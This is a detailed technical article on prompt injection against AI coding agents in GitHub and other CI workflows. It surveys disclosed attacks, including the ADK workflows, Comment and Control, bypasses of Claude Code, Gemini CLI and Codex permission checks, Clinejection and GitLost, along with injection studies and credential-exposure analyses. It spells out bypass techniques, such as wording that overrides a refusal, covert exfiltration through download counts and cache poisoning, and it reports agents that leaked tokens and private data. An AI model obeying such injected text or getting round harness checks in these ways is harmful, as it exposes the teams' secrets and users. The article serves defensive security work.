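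The bot's account was an ordinary user account with collaborator status. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) explains how an outsider could exploit this by writing an issue that induces the analysing agent to post the command. Because the comment comes from a collaborator, it passes the caller gate and starts the more powerful agent. GitHub's rule against workflows triggering each other did not prevent this, because it covers only the repository token and the bot used a personal access token.

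Lisichkin had earlier tested the same idea on a copy of the repository's pull request workflows. At first the agent ignored his instructions because it had been prompted to follow the project's contribution guidelines. It complied once he presented the request as a step the guidelines required. The agent evidently has more trouble recognising an attack when the instruction fits its assigned task.

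Lisichkin's demonstration against the issue workflows went as far as running code on the runner and stealing the bot's token. Google removed both workflows and a related one for pull requests in a change dated 9 June 2026, four days after his report. The case became public in August. According to The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026), Google explained that the workflows processed untrusted content with broad repository credentials. The published demonstrations are not evidence that anyone carried out a real attack or tampered with a release. Google also told Lisichkin that any change would have gone through a further internal review before reaching its codebase.

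A filter that rejects bots might not have helped, because `adk-bot` was technically a user. The gate needed to check where the comment's content came from. Pillar Security, Lisichkin's employer, recommends separate identities for bots and an approval signal that untrusted text cannot produce. A maintainer's approval of a protected GitHub environment would be one such signal, as long as no agent has a credential that can give it.

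### How common the vulnerable pattern is

To find out how many workflows are exposed, Wang and colleagues first examined 1,033 reusable actions, mostly from the AI category of GitHub's marketplace. They used a language model to extract the relevant properties from each action's settings and documentation. When they checked 100 records by hand, they agreed with the model on 95.9% of the fields. Only 21 actions had settings to control who can trigger the action's model.

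That figure overstates the problem, since 301 of the actions turned out not to use a language model. Use is also concentrated in a few products. The ten most widely used actions appear 7,858 times in the collected workflows, and 73% of those uses are of the Claude Code Action or the Codex Action, which both have caller gates.

TaintAWI is an analyser that reads workflow files without running them. It marks any text that an outsider can write as tainted and follows it from field to field. It reports a problem if tainted text reaches an agent's prompt, or if a model's answer to a tainted prompt reaches a command that can change something. It treats every answer to a tainted prompt as tainted too, because the file cannot show what the model will write.

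The analyser examined 13,392 workflows and found such a path in 881 of them. An effective gate blocked the path in 362. The analyser reported the other 519, and after reviewing these by hand, the authors judged 496 to be exploitable (95.6% of those reported and 3.7% of all workflows examined). They assumed an attacker who can open issues and pull requests or post comments, but cannot change the workflow or read its secrets.

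"Exploitable" here means that the authors found an open path, and the figure does not measure how often a model would follow an instruction that arrived along it. Maintainers have partly confirmed the findings. The authors formally reported 85 previously unknown cases and received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases by the time of writing.

Prompt-to-script injection was far more common than prompt-to-agent injection, with 419 cases compared with 103 (26 workflows had both). Most of the exposed workflows don't contain an agent. In 393 of the 496, the model runs through `ai-inference`, an action that sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer.

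Dividing the confirmed cases by the number of workflows that use each action shows large differences:

| Action | Caller gate available | Workflows found | Confirmed exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex Action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code Base Action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Gemini CLI Action | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| `ai-inference` | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

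The comparison is rough, because teams use these actions for different tasks and many `ai-inference` workflows summarise public issues. Of the 519 reported workflows, 93 had copied the old version of GitHub's summary template. The analyser also counts a gate as protection, so the method itself partly produces a lower share for gated actions. Built-in gates still clearly matter in practice, since 335 of the 362 protected workflows relied at least partly on one, and only 56 had a check that the team had added itself.

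The study probably misses some exposed workflows. Wang and colleagues advise teams to put only the issue number in the prompt and let the agent fetch the issue's text with a restricted command. This separates the stranger's text from the maintainers' instructions, but the agent still reads that text, so an injection could still succeed. An analyser that follows text through the workflow file would miss such a workflow. It would also miss the 2 a.m. agent, which fetches its tickets from Linear during the run.

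### Attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues tested whether models follow such instructions. For each run, their framework GitInject creates a new public repository, installs a workflow, and opens an issue or pull request that contains the attack. GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any other project, and GitInject then inspects the result and deletes the repository. A program checks for attacks that leave a visible trace, such as a token in a comment. If success means that a review fails to mention a flaw, another model judges the review, and the researchers checked each of those verdicts themselves.

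They ran eleven attacks against five workflows from four providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. Not every attack applies to every workflow, so there were 23 combinations to test. The attack succeeded with at least one model in 15 of them, and every provider had at least one serious failure.

The next table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model. It leaves out the tests on Cline's workflow and an attack that only runs up costs.

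| Model | Attacks through issue or pull request text | Attacks through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

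Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but only two resisted the attacks in instruction files. One file attack steals a credential, and the other is the manipulated review described earlier, in which the agent overlooks a security flaw. Isbarov and colleagues compared the same attacks by both routes for the seven models that failed to resist the file attacks. The content of the attacks does not explain the difference, because in 10 of 14 comparisons the same attack worked through the file but failed through the pull request's description. In the other four, it worked both ways.

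The exact wording didn't explain the difference either. Isbarov and colleagues had a model write ten paraphrases of each of the two attacks and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the versions in an instruction file succeeded, and all the versions in a pull request description failed.

Isbarov and colleagues also repeated the two attacks with Claude Code on GitLab, another platform for hosting code and running pipelines, and on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Both attacks succeeded in all five runs on each platform when they came through the instruction files. When they came through the pull request description, both failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face the credential theft succeeded in five of five runs and the manipulated review in one of five. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face workflow doesn't separate the description from the operator's instructions,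 but they have not confirmed this. They wrote both workflows themselves, so the results don't measure GitLab's own AI product.

#### Why simulations miss these attacks

Most security benchmarks for agents simulate the tools, returning an invented result when the model issues a command. Isbarov and colleagues compared GitInject with three such benchmarks on 69 test cases, 14 of which succeeded in live runs.

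AgentDojo, the best of the three, missed 10 of the 14 successful attacks and raised 8 false alarms. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14 and raised no false alarms, as would a program that always answered "safe". Yet they matched the live result in 79.7% of cases, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo, so overall agreement is a poor measure here.

The simulators miss attacks because they lack details of the real runner. For example, the `git` command that reveals the repository token on a real runner returns nothing in the simulation, so the benchmark records the attack as failed.

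A simulator can also report a danger that GitHub's rules prevent. In one attack proposed by a model, instructions hidden in a test's error message got an agent to move a release tag to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From a fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow requires. Isbarov and colleagues do not blame the benchmarks, which were not designed for pipelines. Still, a team should test its own workflow on a disposable repository, and from an outside account, before relying on a benchmark score.

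### Whether better models will close the gap

The GitInject results partly support the hope that newer models will solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, while the other models from the same vendors followed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the test, also followed both. It did resist an attempt to manipulate its review through the pull request description, which worked on the two Flash models.

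Two file attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, and the tests do not show why the two models resisted. Isbarov and colleagues did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which may do better or worse. They told the vendors about the attacks before publishing, so the products may have changed since the tests.

Instruction files are likely to remain harder for a model to handle than pull request descriptions. A model can recognise a pull request description as someone else's text and learn to distrust instructions in it. Once the harness has loaded a file as project instructions, the model can only use the content to judge whether it came from the maintainers or a stranger. That is difficult because an instruction to leave certain checks to the security team, for example, could well be genuine.

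Claude Code's different results on GitHub and Hugging Face suggest that a model's resistance also depends on the workflow around it. A team can lose this resistance by switching to a cheaper model for routine work, since Claude Haiku 4.5 followed both files that Opus 4.7 resisted. Some attacks work even when the model refuses. An outsider can submit a pull request with a very long description, which the agent has to process before it can refuse. Isbarov and colleagues measured a cost of $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused.

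The results for the resistant models are also less certain than they look. Each attack ran five times, and no successes in five runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 43.4%, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval (a standard way to estimate a rate from a small number of trials). If an attack never succeeds in *n* runs, the upper end is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96, so five runs give 3.84/8.84. A team would need 73 runs without a success to bring it down to 5%.

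The true rates are probably much lower than 43% in most cases. On GitHub, more than 50 combinations of attack and model were tested, and each succeeded in either all five attempts or none. If many of the true rates were in the middle, some results would have been mixed. But this does not establish the rate for any particular combination, because an attack that works one time in five would still fail all five attempts about a third of the time.

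An attacker who can keep trying can succeed even with a fairly low success rate per attempt. Opening a pull request is free, and if each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten will work is 89%. A caller gate that keeps the attacker from starting the agent blocks all ten attempts, whichever model the team uses.

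## Credentials the agent can reach during a run

Once an outsider's instruction gets through to the agent, the damage depends largely on which credentials the agent can reach. A credential is reachable if any process the agent can start can read or use it, even if nobody gave it to the agent. For example, a token that the team meant only for an earlier step of the job, or only for the harness, is reachable if the agent can run a program that finds it.

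Under this definition, an agent can usually reach more credentials than appear in the workflow file. An agent with a shell can start almost any program on the runner, and each program normally has the same rights as the harness that launched it. For the 2 a.m. run, the team would have to search the whole machine for credentials as well as check the tools it has granted the agent.

### Where to look

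| Place | What it may hold | Why the agent can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | The model's API key and tokens for GitHub, Linear or Slack | A program normally inherits the variables of the process that started it |
| Parent processes | Variables that the harness removed before it ran a command | On Linux, a process can often read the variables of other processes under the same account |
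| Settings of the copied repository | The repository token, which the standard checkout action stores there | Any program that can read the project folder can read its settings |
| Caches | Packages and build files | A later job may run these files with credentials of its own |
| Logs | Values that an earlier step printed | The agent may have a tool for reading build logs |
| Connector configuration | Tokens for MCP servers that run on the same machine | The harness needs the configuration to start the server, and the agent's programs can often open the same file |

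Some harnesses remove secrets from the environment before they run a shell command. Gemini CLI did this, but Elad Meged of Novee Security found that the command could still read the original variables from its parent process. Arent writes in notes on Meged's conference talk that the secrets had been hidden from one view but never moved.

Anthropic's action had a similar gap. Microsoft (2026) disclosed in June that the action could expose workflow secrets when the agent processed untrusted content from GitHub. The harness isolated shell commands but not its own file-reading tool, so that tool could read variables that still contained the secrets, according to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.128. In both products, the harness blocked one way of reading the secret but left the secret on the machine. It is more reliable to keep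 the secret where the agent's processes can't inspect it, as credential proxies are designed to do.

### Using a credential without reading it

An agent can misuse a credential that it cannot read. If the 2 a.m. agent works through hosted connectors, the vendor keeps the Linear token out of the agent's reach. The agent can still use the connector to close every ticket, and Linear will accept the request because the token is valid. An attacker could therefore get the tickets closed through the agent without obtaining the token.

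Hiding a token's value from the agent limits the damage an attacker can do. An attacker who copies a token can use it from any computer, for anything it permits, until it expires or someone revokes it. An attacker who controls only the agent can use only the agent's tools and loses access when the run ends. Hiding the token helps less if the agent has a shell with a logged-in command-line program, because the agent can have that program send almost any request with the stored token.

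The PocketOS deletion shows why tools that look for leaked secrets can't prevent misuse. The agent sent the token only to Railway, which had issued it, so a log filter or secret scanner would have found no leak. A team needs to know what each credential allows the agent to do, even if the team is confident that the agent can't read the credential's value.

### How a secret leaves through a permitted channel

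To steal a credential, an attacker also has to get it off the runner. An egress allowlist can block a direct transfer to the attacker's server, but it can't block a transfer through a channel the agent needs for its work, such as a commit or the description of a draft pull request.

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack of this kind, which he called Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he worked on it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The attacker uses GitHub both to give the agent instructions and to collect the secrets, so the attack needs no outside server. The name covers the Gemini and Copilot attacks described earlier and a third on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review.

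According to VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, Anthropic's workflow inserted a pull request's title into the prompt and ran Claude without strict limits on its tools. This design relied on the title only describing the change. Guan wrote a title that got Claude to read the environment variables, which included the model's API key and the repository token, and return them as a "security finding". The workflow then posted the finding as a comment, as it normally does with findings.

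GitHub had protected its Copilot agent more heavily. In his post, which the security news site ThreatCluster reproduces, Guan lists three defences that operate during a run: a filter on environment variables, a scanner for secrets and a network firewall. He got past all three. The firewall was inherently weak against this attack because it must allow traffic to GitHub for the agent to open a pull request.

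Secret scanners, like GitHub's log filter, can miss a token that the agent has encoded. They are better at catching a token that the agent has accidentally copied into a source file. GitHub now scans code written by other vendors' agents, including Claude and Codex, for secrets, according to its *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026). Scanning code does not cover the agent's comments or web requests.

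Opinions differ on how serious Comment and Control was. Anthropic rated its case critical and raised the score from 9.3 to 9.4, according to a Register article reproduced by ThreatCluster. OffSeq's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* rated the overall impact medium and recorded no known attacks outside the research. The difference may be partly due to the conditions an attack requires. GitHub normally withholds secrets from pull requests from forks, so an outsider could not always attack through a pull request. The Gemini attack started from an issue, where this protection does not apply.

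It is less clear what the vendors fixed. OffSeq listed the patch status as unconfirmed, but Guan mentioned users still on vulnerable versions, which implies that safer ones exist. A team that used any of the three products before April 2026 should check its version and tool settings rather than assume it has received an update.

### Checks that miss what the system will do

Many harnesses decide whether to allow an action by inspecting its text. This fails if the system interprets the text differently from the check. For example, an earlier version of Claude Code fetched pages from trusted websites without asking, but it checked only how an address began to decide whether it was trusted. An address can begin with a trusted name and still belong to someone else. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, rates this flaw 7.1 out of 10.

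Meged found more elaborate versions of the problem in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, and presented them at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged attacked each vendor's own repository with the default configuration, so the vendors could not blame the results on a customer's mistake. Novee sells automated security testing and benefits from the attention, but the vendors' fixes and two public advisories support the main findings.

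#### Three rounds with Claude Code

Anthropic's action automatically approved certain `git` commands and ran 23 checks on them, including checks for punctuation that would start a second command. Meged used a permitted command with an option that takes the name of a program. The checks treated the name as harmless text, but `git` ran the program, which exposed every secret in the workflow. Anthropic then removed most shell commands from the default configuration.

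Claude Code still approved more than 40 commands without asking because they only read data. A second list was supposed to confine these commands to the project folder but covered only a few of them. Meged could therefore read files anywhere on the runner, including the one that exposes environment variables. According to Arent, Anthropic first replied that this was outside its threat model and that it had never intended the folder restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to get data out. Meged found one in a reporting option that wrote the result of every tool call to the job's summary page, and Anthropic closed that channel.

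The agent could still read files, so Meged looked for another way to get secrets out. Claude Code's web tool could fetch pages from about 98 approved hosts without asking permission, so that agents could look up documentation. One of these hosts was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and see how often it has been downloaded. The agent could encode a secret in the public download counts by choosing which of the attacker's files to request. Each request conveys very little information, but credentials are short enough to send this way. A filter on outgoing text would not catch the leak, because the secret never appears in any message.

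Anthropic fixed this last flaw in version 2.1.163. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) gives it a severity of 6.0 and notes that the automatic approval applied even if a team had restricted the agent's tools. The score is moderate partly because the attacker must first get untrusted text into the agent's context, which is much easier in a workflow that reads public issues than on a developer's laptop.

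Meged told Help Net Security that each fix closed the hole he had reported, but that he also learned from it where to look next. His attacks became harder to detect with each round, and the last one left no logs and made no connection to a server of his own. Other researchers also bypassed these controls. One of them, RyotaK, reported about fifty ways around Claude Code's permission and command checks, according to trackr.live.

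#### Gemini CLI and Codex

In Google's case, the harness did not apply a check at all. A team could give Gemini CLI a list of permitted commands, but the harness ignored the list's details in the mode that approves every tool call automatically, so a team that allowed one harmless shell command allowed every shell command.

Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), covers a second flaw. In automated runs, Gemini CLI trusted whatever folder it started in and loaded settings from it. If the folder contained a stranger's pull request, those settings could cause the stranger's code to run. The advisory credits Meged and Lisichkin and has a severity of 10.0, the maximum. This score is not directly comparable to the Claude Code entry's because it uses an older version of the scoring system.

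Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI has enforced the command list in this mode and loaded the settings only after a team explicitly trusts the folder. The team does this by setting a variable. Google tells teams that process only trusted input to set it, and tells teams that process outsiders' text to harden their workflow before setting it. Setting the variable therefore adds no protection, and a team that sets it only to fix a broken pipeline will restore the old risk.

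OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues checked only part of what the agent produced. It ran Codex twice in one job, using the same folder both times. The first run read the stranger's issue, and a conventional program checked its answer. The second run had a GitHub token so that it could apply a label. Meged got the first run to write an `AGENTS.md` file in the shared folder, and the second run loaded the file as project instructions. The first run's answer was still valid, so it passed the check.

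OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the repository, made the sandbox read-only and added `AGENTS.md` to the files that Codex protects. The first two changes address the cause more directly because they also stop the first run from leaving behind other files that Codex doesn't protect.

Meged recommends that a harness recheck an action at the point where it takes effect, since a decision that was correct earlier may no longer hold. A read-only command is safe if its output stays in the conversation, but not if a later step publishes that output. For the 2 a.m. run, a team could trace each file and message the agent produces to the next program that uses it, and compare that program's permissions with the agent's. This takes longer than reviewing a list of permitted commands, but it would have revealed the problem in OpenAI's workflow.

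### From an issue title to a package release

Cline's pipeline had such a path between two workflows. Cline publishes a command-line version of its coding agent through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 21 December 2025, it added a workflow that used Anthropic's action to sort new issues. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. *Post-mortem*, the company's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), describes this as equivalent to giving every GitHub user a shell.

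The sorting workflow could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not change the code and had no credentials for publishing releases. However, it shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which saved time by keeping downloaded packages for later runs. Willison (2026) explains that both workflows used the same name for the stored packages, so the release workflow would load whatever the sorting workflow had left under that name.

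An attacker could use an issue title to reach a release credential in stages. The title makes the sorting agent run the attacker's code, which replaces the packages in the cache. That night, the release workflow loads the altered packages and runs them with access to its publishing tokens. These tokens should count as reachable because a later process that runs the agent's files can read them, even though no process the agent starts can.

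Khan (2026), who discovered the flaw, notes in *Clinejection* that the tokens for publishing nightly test versions could also publish production releases. Neither npm nor the two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension separated these permissions, so Cline's separate workflows for the two kinds of release gave no protection once someone had the nightly tokens.

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until he published his findings 39 days later, on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable workflows within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one.

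Eight days later, on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the Cline command-line tool. The release was available for about eight hours. It contained the normal program plus a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project that users had not asked for. Cline compared its releases with their source code and found no other unauthorised versions. The same token would have allowed the attacker to add a program that stole users' credentials.

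The unauthorised release is confirmed, but how the attacker got the token is not. The Hacker News (2026) and Willison both treat the release as the result of the attack that Khan described, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* states that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. In a note that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Khan denies having carried out overt tests on Cline. Rizwan describes how an attacker could have used the cache and says that a third party used the still-active token, but does not show how that party obtained it. The attack Khan described is the most likely explanation, but the incident is stronger evidence of a stolen release token than of a successful prompt injection.

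Cline removed the sorting workflows and stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It also replaced its permanent npm token with short-lived identity tokens from GitHub Actions, leaving no stored npm token to steal. After replacing a credential, staff now test whether the old one still works. This check needs no new technology, and it would have prevented the February release even with every other weakness still in place.

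### Whether vendors should publish advisories

A team can only update a vulnerable agent if it knows about the vulnerability. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, Google and GitHub's owner Microsoft issued no public advisories for Comment and Control and assigned no CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for known vulnerabilities. The companies paid Guan for his reports: $100 from Anthropic, $500 from GitHub and, according to Guan's own post, $1,337 from Google.

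Guan objects because many teams pin their workflow to one version of an action, which is normally good practice. He told The Register, in an interview that ThreatCluster reproduces, that he knew some users were still on a vulnerable version and might never find out. Automated tools that warn teams about outdated software also depend on published records, so an improvement to the vendor's documentation doesn't trigger a warning.

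Vendors sometimes respond to reports of prompt injection by saying that the behaviour is expected or that the risk is part of the design. This is partly reasonable, because a conventional advisory names the affected versions and a fixed version, but no version of a language model is immune to prompt injection. If vendors issued an advisory for every successful injection, teams would receive many warnings that they could not resolve by updating. Whether an injection causes harm also depends on the permissions and secrets the customer gives the agent.

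Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes a behaviour closely related to the Codex case, in which Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI continue to trust a folder after its contents have changed. Mindgard reports that all three vendors, including OpenAI, confirmed this as intended. Users might reasonably want to avoid approving the same project repeatedly, but their first approval then covers later changes, including files that did not exist when they gave it.

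A vendor that calls a behaviour intended may be judging only one part of an attack. Anthropic considered unrestricted file reading to be outside its threat model, and Meged then used it in two successful thefts. He also criticises paying for each bypass separately, because it suggests that the problem is solved when the underlying weakness remains. Google's experience partly supports him. Daelman reported a prompt injection flaw in Google's own Gemini CLI repository in *PromptPwnd*, and Google patched it within four days. Meged later extracted secrets from the same repository by another route.

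The vendors' conduct weakens the case against advisories. Google published one for Gemini CLI later in April 2026 that covers configuration as well as versions. The action normally installs the latest Gemini CLI, according to the advisory, but teams that pinned a version have to upgrade, and Google asks all users to review their workflows. Anthropic published an advisory for the Hugging Face channel on 13 June, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316*. That flaw has a severity score of 6.0. Anthropic gave its Comment and Control case 9.4 but published no advisory for it, so severity evidently did not decide which flaw it told customers about.

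Guan has the stronger argument wherever a vendor has changed the product in response to a report. A team running Claude Code 2.1.130, for example, has the fix for Microsoft's finding but not the fix for the Hugging Face channel, and needs a public record to know that. Where no fixed version exists, an advisory can still name the unsafe configuration, as Google's did. Until vendors publish advisories consistently, a team that pins its agent to one version should also assign someone to read the release notes and researchers' disclosures.

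## One agent with access to several team accounts

A team usually connects an agent's accounts one at a time, and permissions that are each reasonable can together let the agent leak data. For example, someone lets the agent read Linear tickets that contain confidential customer notes, and a month later someone else lets it comment on public issues. The agent can now copy the notes into a public comment, which it couldn't do if it saw only public code or had no way to send anything out.

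Combined authority is everything an agent can do by using its permissions together in one run. The connected services can't check it because none of them has information about the requests sent to the others. Linear, for example, receives only a valid request to read a note, and GitHub receives only a valid request to post a comment. The team therefore has to assess the combination itself, and reassess it whenever it adds a connector.

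### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one chose the billing file in that directory. The user had no right to change the billing records, but the compiler did, and it overwrote them. The operating system had checked only whether the compiler could write to the file, not whose request it was carrying out.

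A prompt-injected agent fits this definition. A stranger who writes an error report can't open the company's private repositories, but the agent can, and the stranger can use the report's text to get it to do so.

Hardy's remedy was to tie permission to the request, so that the compiler would open the user's output file with the user's rights and the statistics file with its own. This is hard to do with an agent because the harness would have to identify whose text led to each tool call, and the model's request for a file doesn't reliably show that. It is easier to limit which texts and permissions are combined in one run.

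### Eighteen ways to leak data

Suppose the company gives the agent broad connectors for the 2 a.m. run, so it can also read Slack history and customer notes that its task does not require. The agent can then read text from outsiders in public issues, tickets that Linear creates from support mail, and error reports. It can also read private data in the private repositories, Slack history and the customer notes in Linear, and it can send data out through public comments and web requests. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the same two routes, warning that a prompt-injected agent can upload secrets to the web or hide them in public issues, pull requests and comments.

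A leak path combines one source, one store and one channel, so the number of paths is 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. On one of them, a user types an instruction into a form that then fails. The agent reads the error report, searches Slack for passwords and requests a web page whose address contains what it found. The calculation applies the lethal trifecta to a list of real accounts, and it shows the effect of removing something:

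| Setup | Sources | Stores | Channels | Leak paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full 2 a.m. run | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Without Slack history | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Without web requests | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Without any private store | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Without any outside text | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

These figures count paths and don't measure probability. Blocking web requests halves the count but barely hinders an attacker who can use a public comment just as easily. The paths also aren't independent, because a single injected instruction can tell the agent to search all three stores. A run with 9 paths may therefore be about as dangerous as one with 18. Only a count of zero has a clear meaning, which is that an outsider has no route of this kind, however persuasive the injected text is.

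Even a count of zero paths is reliable only if the accounts are sorted correctly. An error report may contain the customer's email address or a session token along with the text the customer typed. In that case, it is a private store as well as a source, and the full run has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 paths.

### Splitting the work between two agents

The company could use two agents instead. A reading agent would have access to the public issues, support tickets and error reports but no private store, which gives 3 × 0 × 2 = 0 paths. A repair agent would have access to the private stores but no outside text, which gives 0 × 3 × 2 = 0 paths. If error reports also count as private, the reading agent has 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 paths. The company can remove these by taking away the reading agent's ability to post public comments and make web requests, neither of which it needs to sort bugs.

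The split is awkward in Linear, which holds both support tickets and customer notes, sometimes on the same page. A connector with general read access lets each agent read both. The company would need to use a narrower tool, such as a small program that fetches only the text of support tickets, or keep the customer notes somewhere else.

#### What the agents may tell each other

The repair agent has to learn about the bug, and if the reading agent writes it a summary, an outsider can try to get an instruction into that summary. The repair agent then receives outside text indirectly from all three sources and again has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 paths. The attack is now harder because the instruction must remain in the summary and influence both models, but no barrier prevents it. In OpenAI's workflow for duplicate issues, one run similarly passed instructions to the next through a file in a shared folder.

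Vendors label text passed to an agent, which helps somewhat. According to Anthropic, when a program starts one of its scheduled tasks and sends it text, the text arrives marked as untrusted data, with a direction not to follow any instructions it contains unless the task's saved prompt says to. The repair agent's prompt would have to tell it to act on the bug report, so the model would still have to separate the description of the bug from any instructions hidden in it. The service also does not parse the text, so even a structured report arrives as a single string.

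A stricter handoff allows only fixed fields. The reading agent picks a component, an error type and a severity from lists, and a conventional program rejects anything else. With 40 components, 12 error types and 4 severities, each message is one of 1,920 possibilities (40 × 12 × 4), or about 11 bits of information. An outsider may still influence the choice and cause a night's work to be wasted on the wrong component, but can't use the fields to write a new instruction.

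If the repair agent can use the ticket number to open the ticket, it is still exposed to the customer's text. To prevent this, a conventional program can keep the number and update the ticket when the repair agent has finished.

Fixed fields work reasonably well for crashes. The program can add the file and line from the stack trace, after checking that both exist in the repository, and a competent agent can often start from there. They work badly for bugs that someone has to explain. If a customer writes that an invoice is wrong when they apply a voucher after changing the currency, the fields might reduce this to "billing, wrong result, severity 2". Without the steps to reproduce the bug, the repair agent may fix something else or nothing. The company could let the agents handle crashes overnight and have a developer rewrite other reports in the morning, but this loses some of the benefit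 of the nightly run, especially if few of the company's bugs are crashes.

A product's memory feature can also undo the split. Cursor's automations keep notes between runs by default, and Cursor warns that untrusted input may lead to malicious memories that affect later runs. If an automation reads public issues in one run and private data in a later one, its notes are another free-text handoff between them.

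### GitLost

In July 2026, Levi showed in *GitLost* how such a combination leaks data in GitHub Agentic Workflows. Levi leads research at Noma Security, which sells products for controlling agents. The workflow he attacked started when someone assigned an issue in a public repository. The agent read the issue's title and body, could reply with a comment, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

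The issue looked like a request from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. It included a question about what the README file in a private repository said. An automation assigned the issue, and assigning it started the agent. The agent fetched the README files of a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment.

GitHub keeps credentials away from the agent and sends its changes through a separate job, but neither measure prevented the leak, because the agent did not need to see a token and the team had allowed it to post comments. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the instruction when it stood alone but complied when the word "Additionally" came before it, which made the request look like part of an existing task.

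Noma used its own repositories, so the test did not expose any company's data. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the attack also targeted a third repository, which had no README. Leaking a README is usually harmless, but the agent could presumably have fetched source code with the same access.

Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes an earlier attack of the same kind, on GitHub's MCP server. A public issue contained a request for a list of all the other repositories a user was working on. When the user told Claude to look at the issues, Claude opened a pull request that revealed the names of private repositories. That attack needed a user to start the agent, whereas an automation started it in GitLost.

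#### Vulnerability or misconfiguration

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights describes an over-permissioned workflow with a guardrail that an attacker could get past with the right wording. The permissions support the second description, because a workflow can read other repositories only if the team adds a personal access token. A workflow that stays within its own repository no longer needs a personal token and can use the built-in one. GitHub also states that its use of separate stages does not protect against wrongly assigned permissions.

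GitHub's defaults nevertheless make a broad token more dangerous. The `allowed-repos` setting limits which repositories the agent can access, but it defaults to "all", meaning every repository the token can open. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that this filter can narrow a token's access but never widen it. A team could have prevented this leak by listing only public repositories, even with the same token and a model equally vulnerable to prompt injection. *The Next Web*'s conclusion that GitLost has no code fix is therefore true of prompt injection in general but too pessimistic about this leak.

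In public repositories, the same filter by default hides issues and comments from the agent unless their author is an owner, member or collaborator, or a maintainer has approved them. If it works as documented, it should hide a stranger's issue from the agent's GitHub tools, but it is unclear whether it was active in Noma's test. An issue opened by the repository's owner would have passed the filter anyway, so the demonstration is better evidence of what a misled agent can publish than of what any stranger can achieve against the default settings.

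The filter also has gaps that matter for the 2 a.m. run:

- It checks what GitHub's tools return, so it does not cover Linear tickets or error reports, and a workflow that pastes an issue directly into the prompt may bypass it.
- It treats everything in a private repository as approved. If a company turns support mail into private issues, the customers' text counts as trusted.
- Maintainers can choose labels that mark an outsider's issue as approved, so an automatic issue labeller could defeat the filter.

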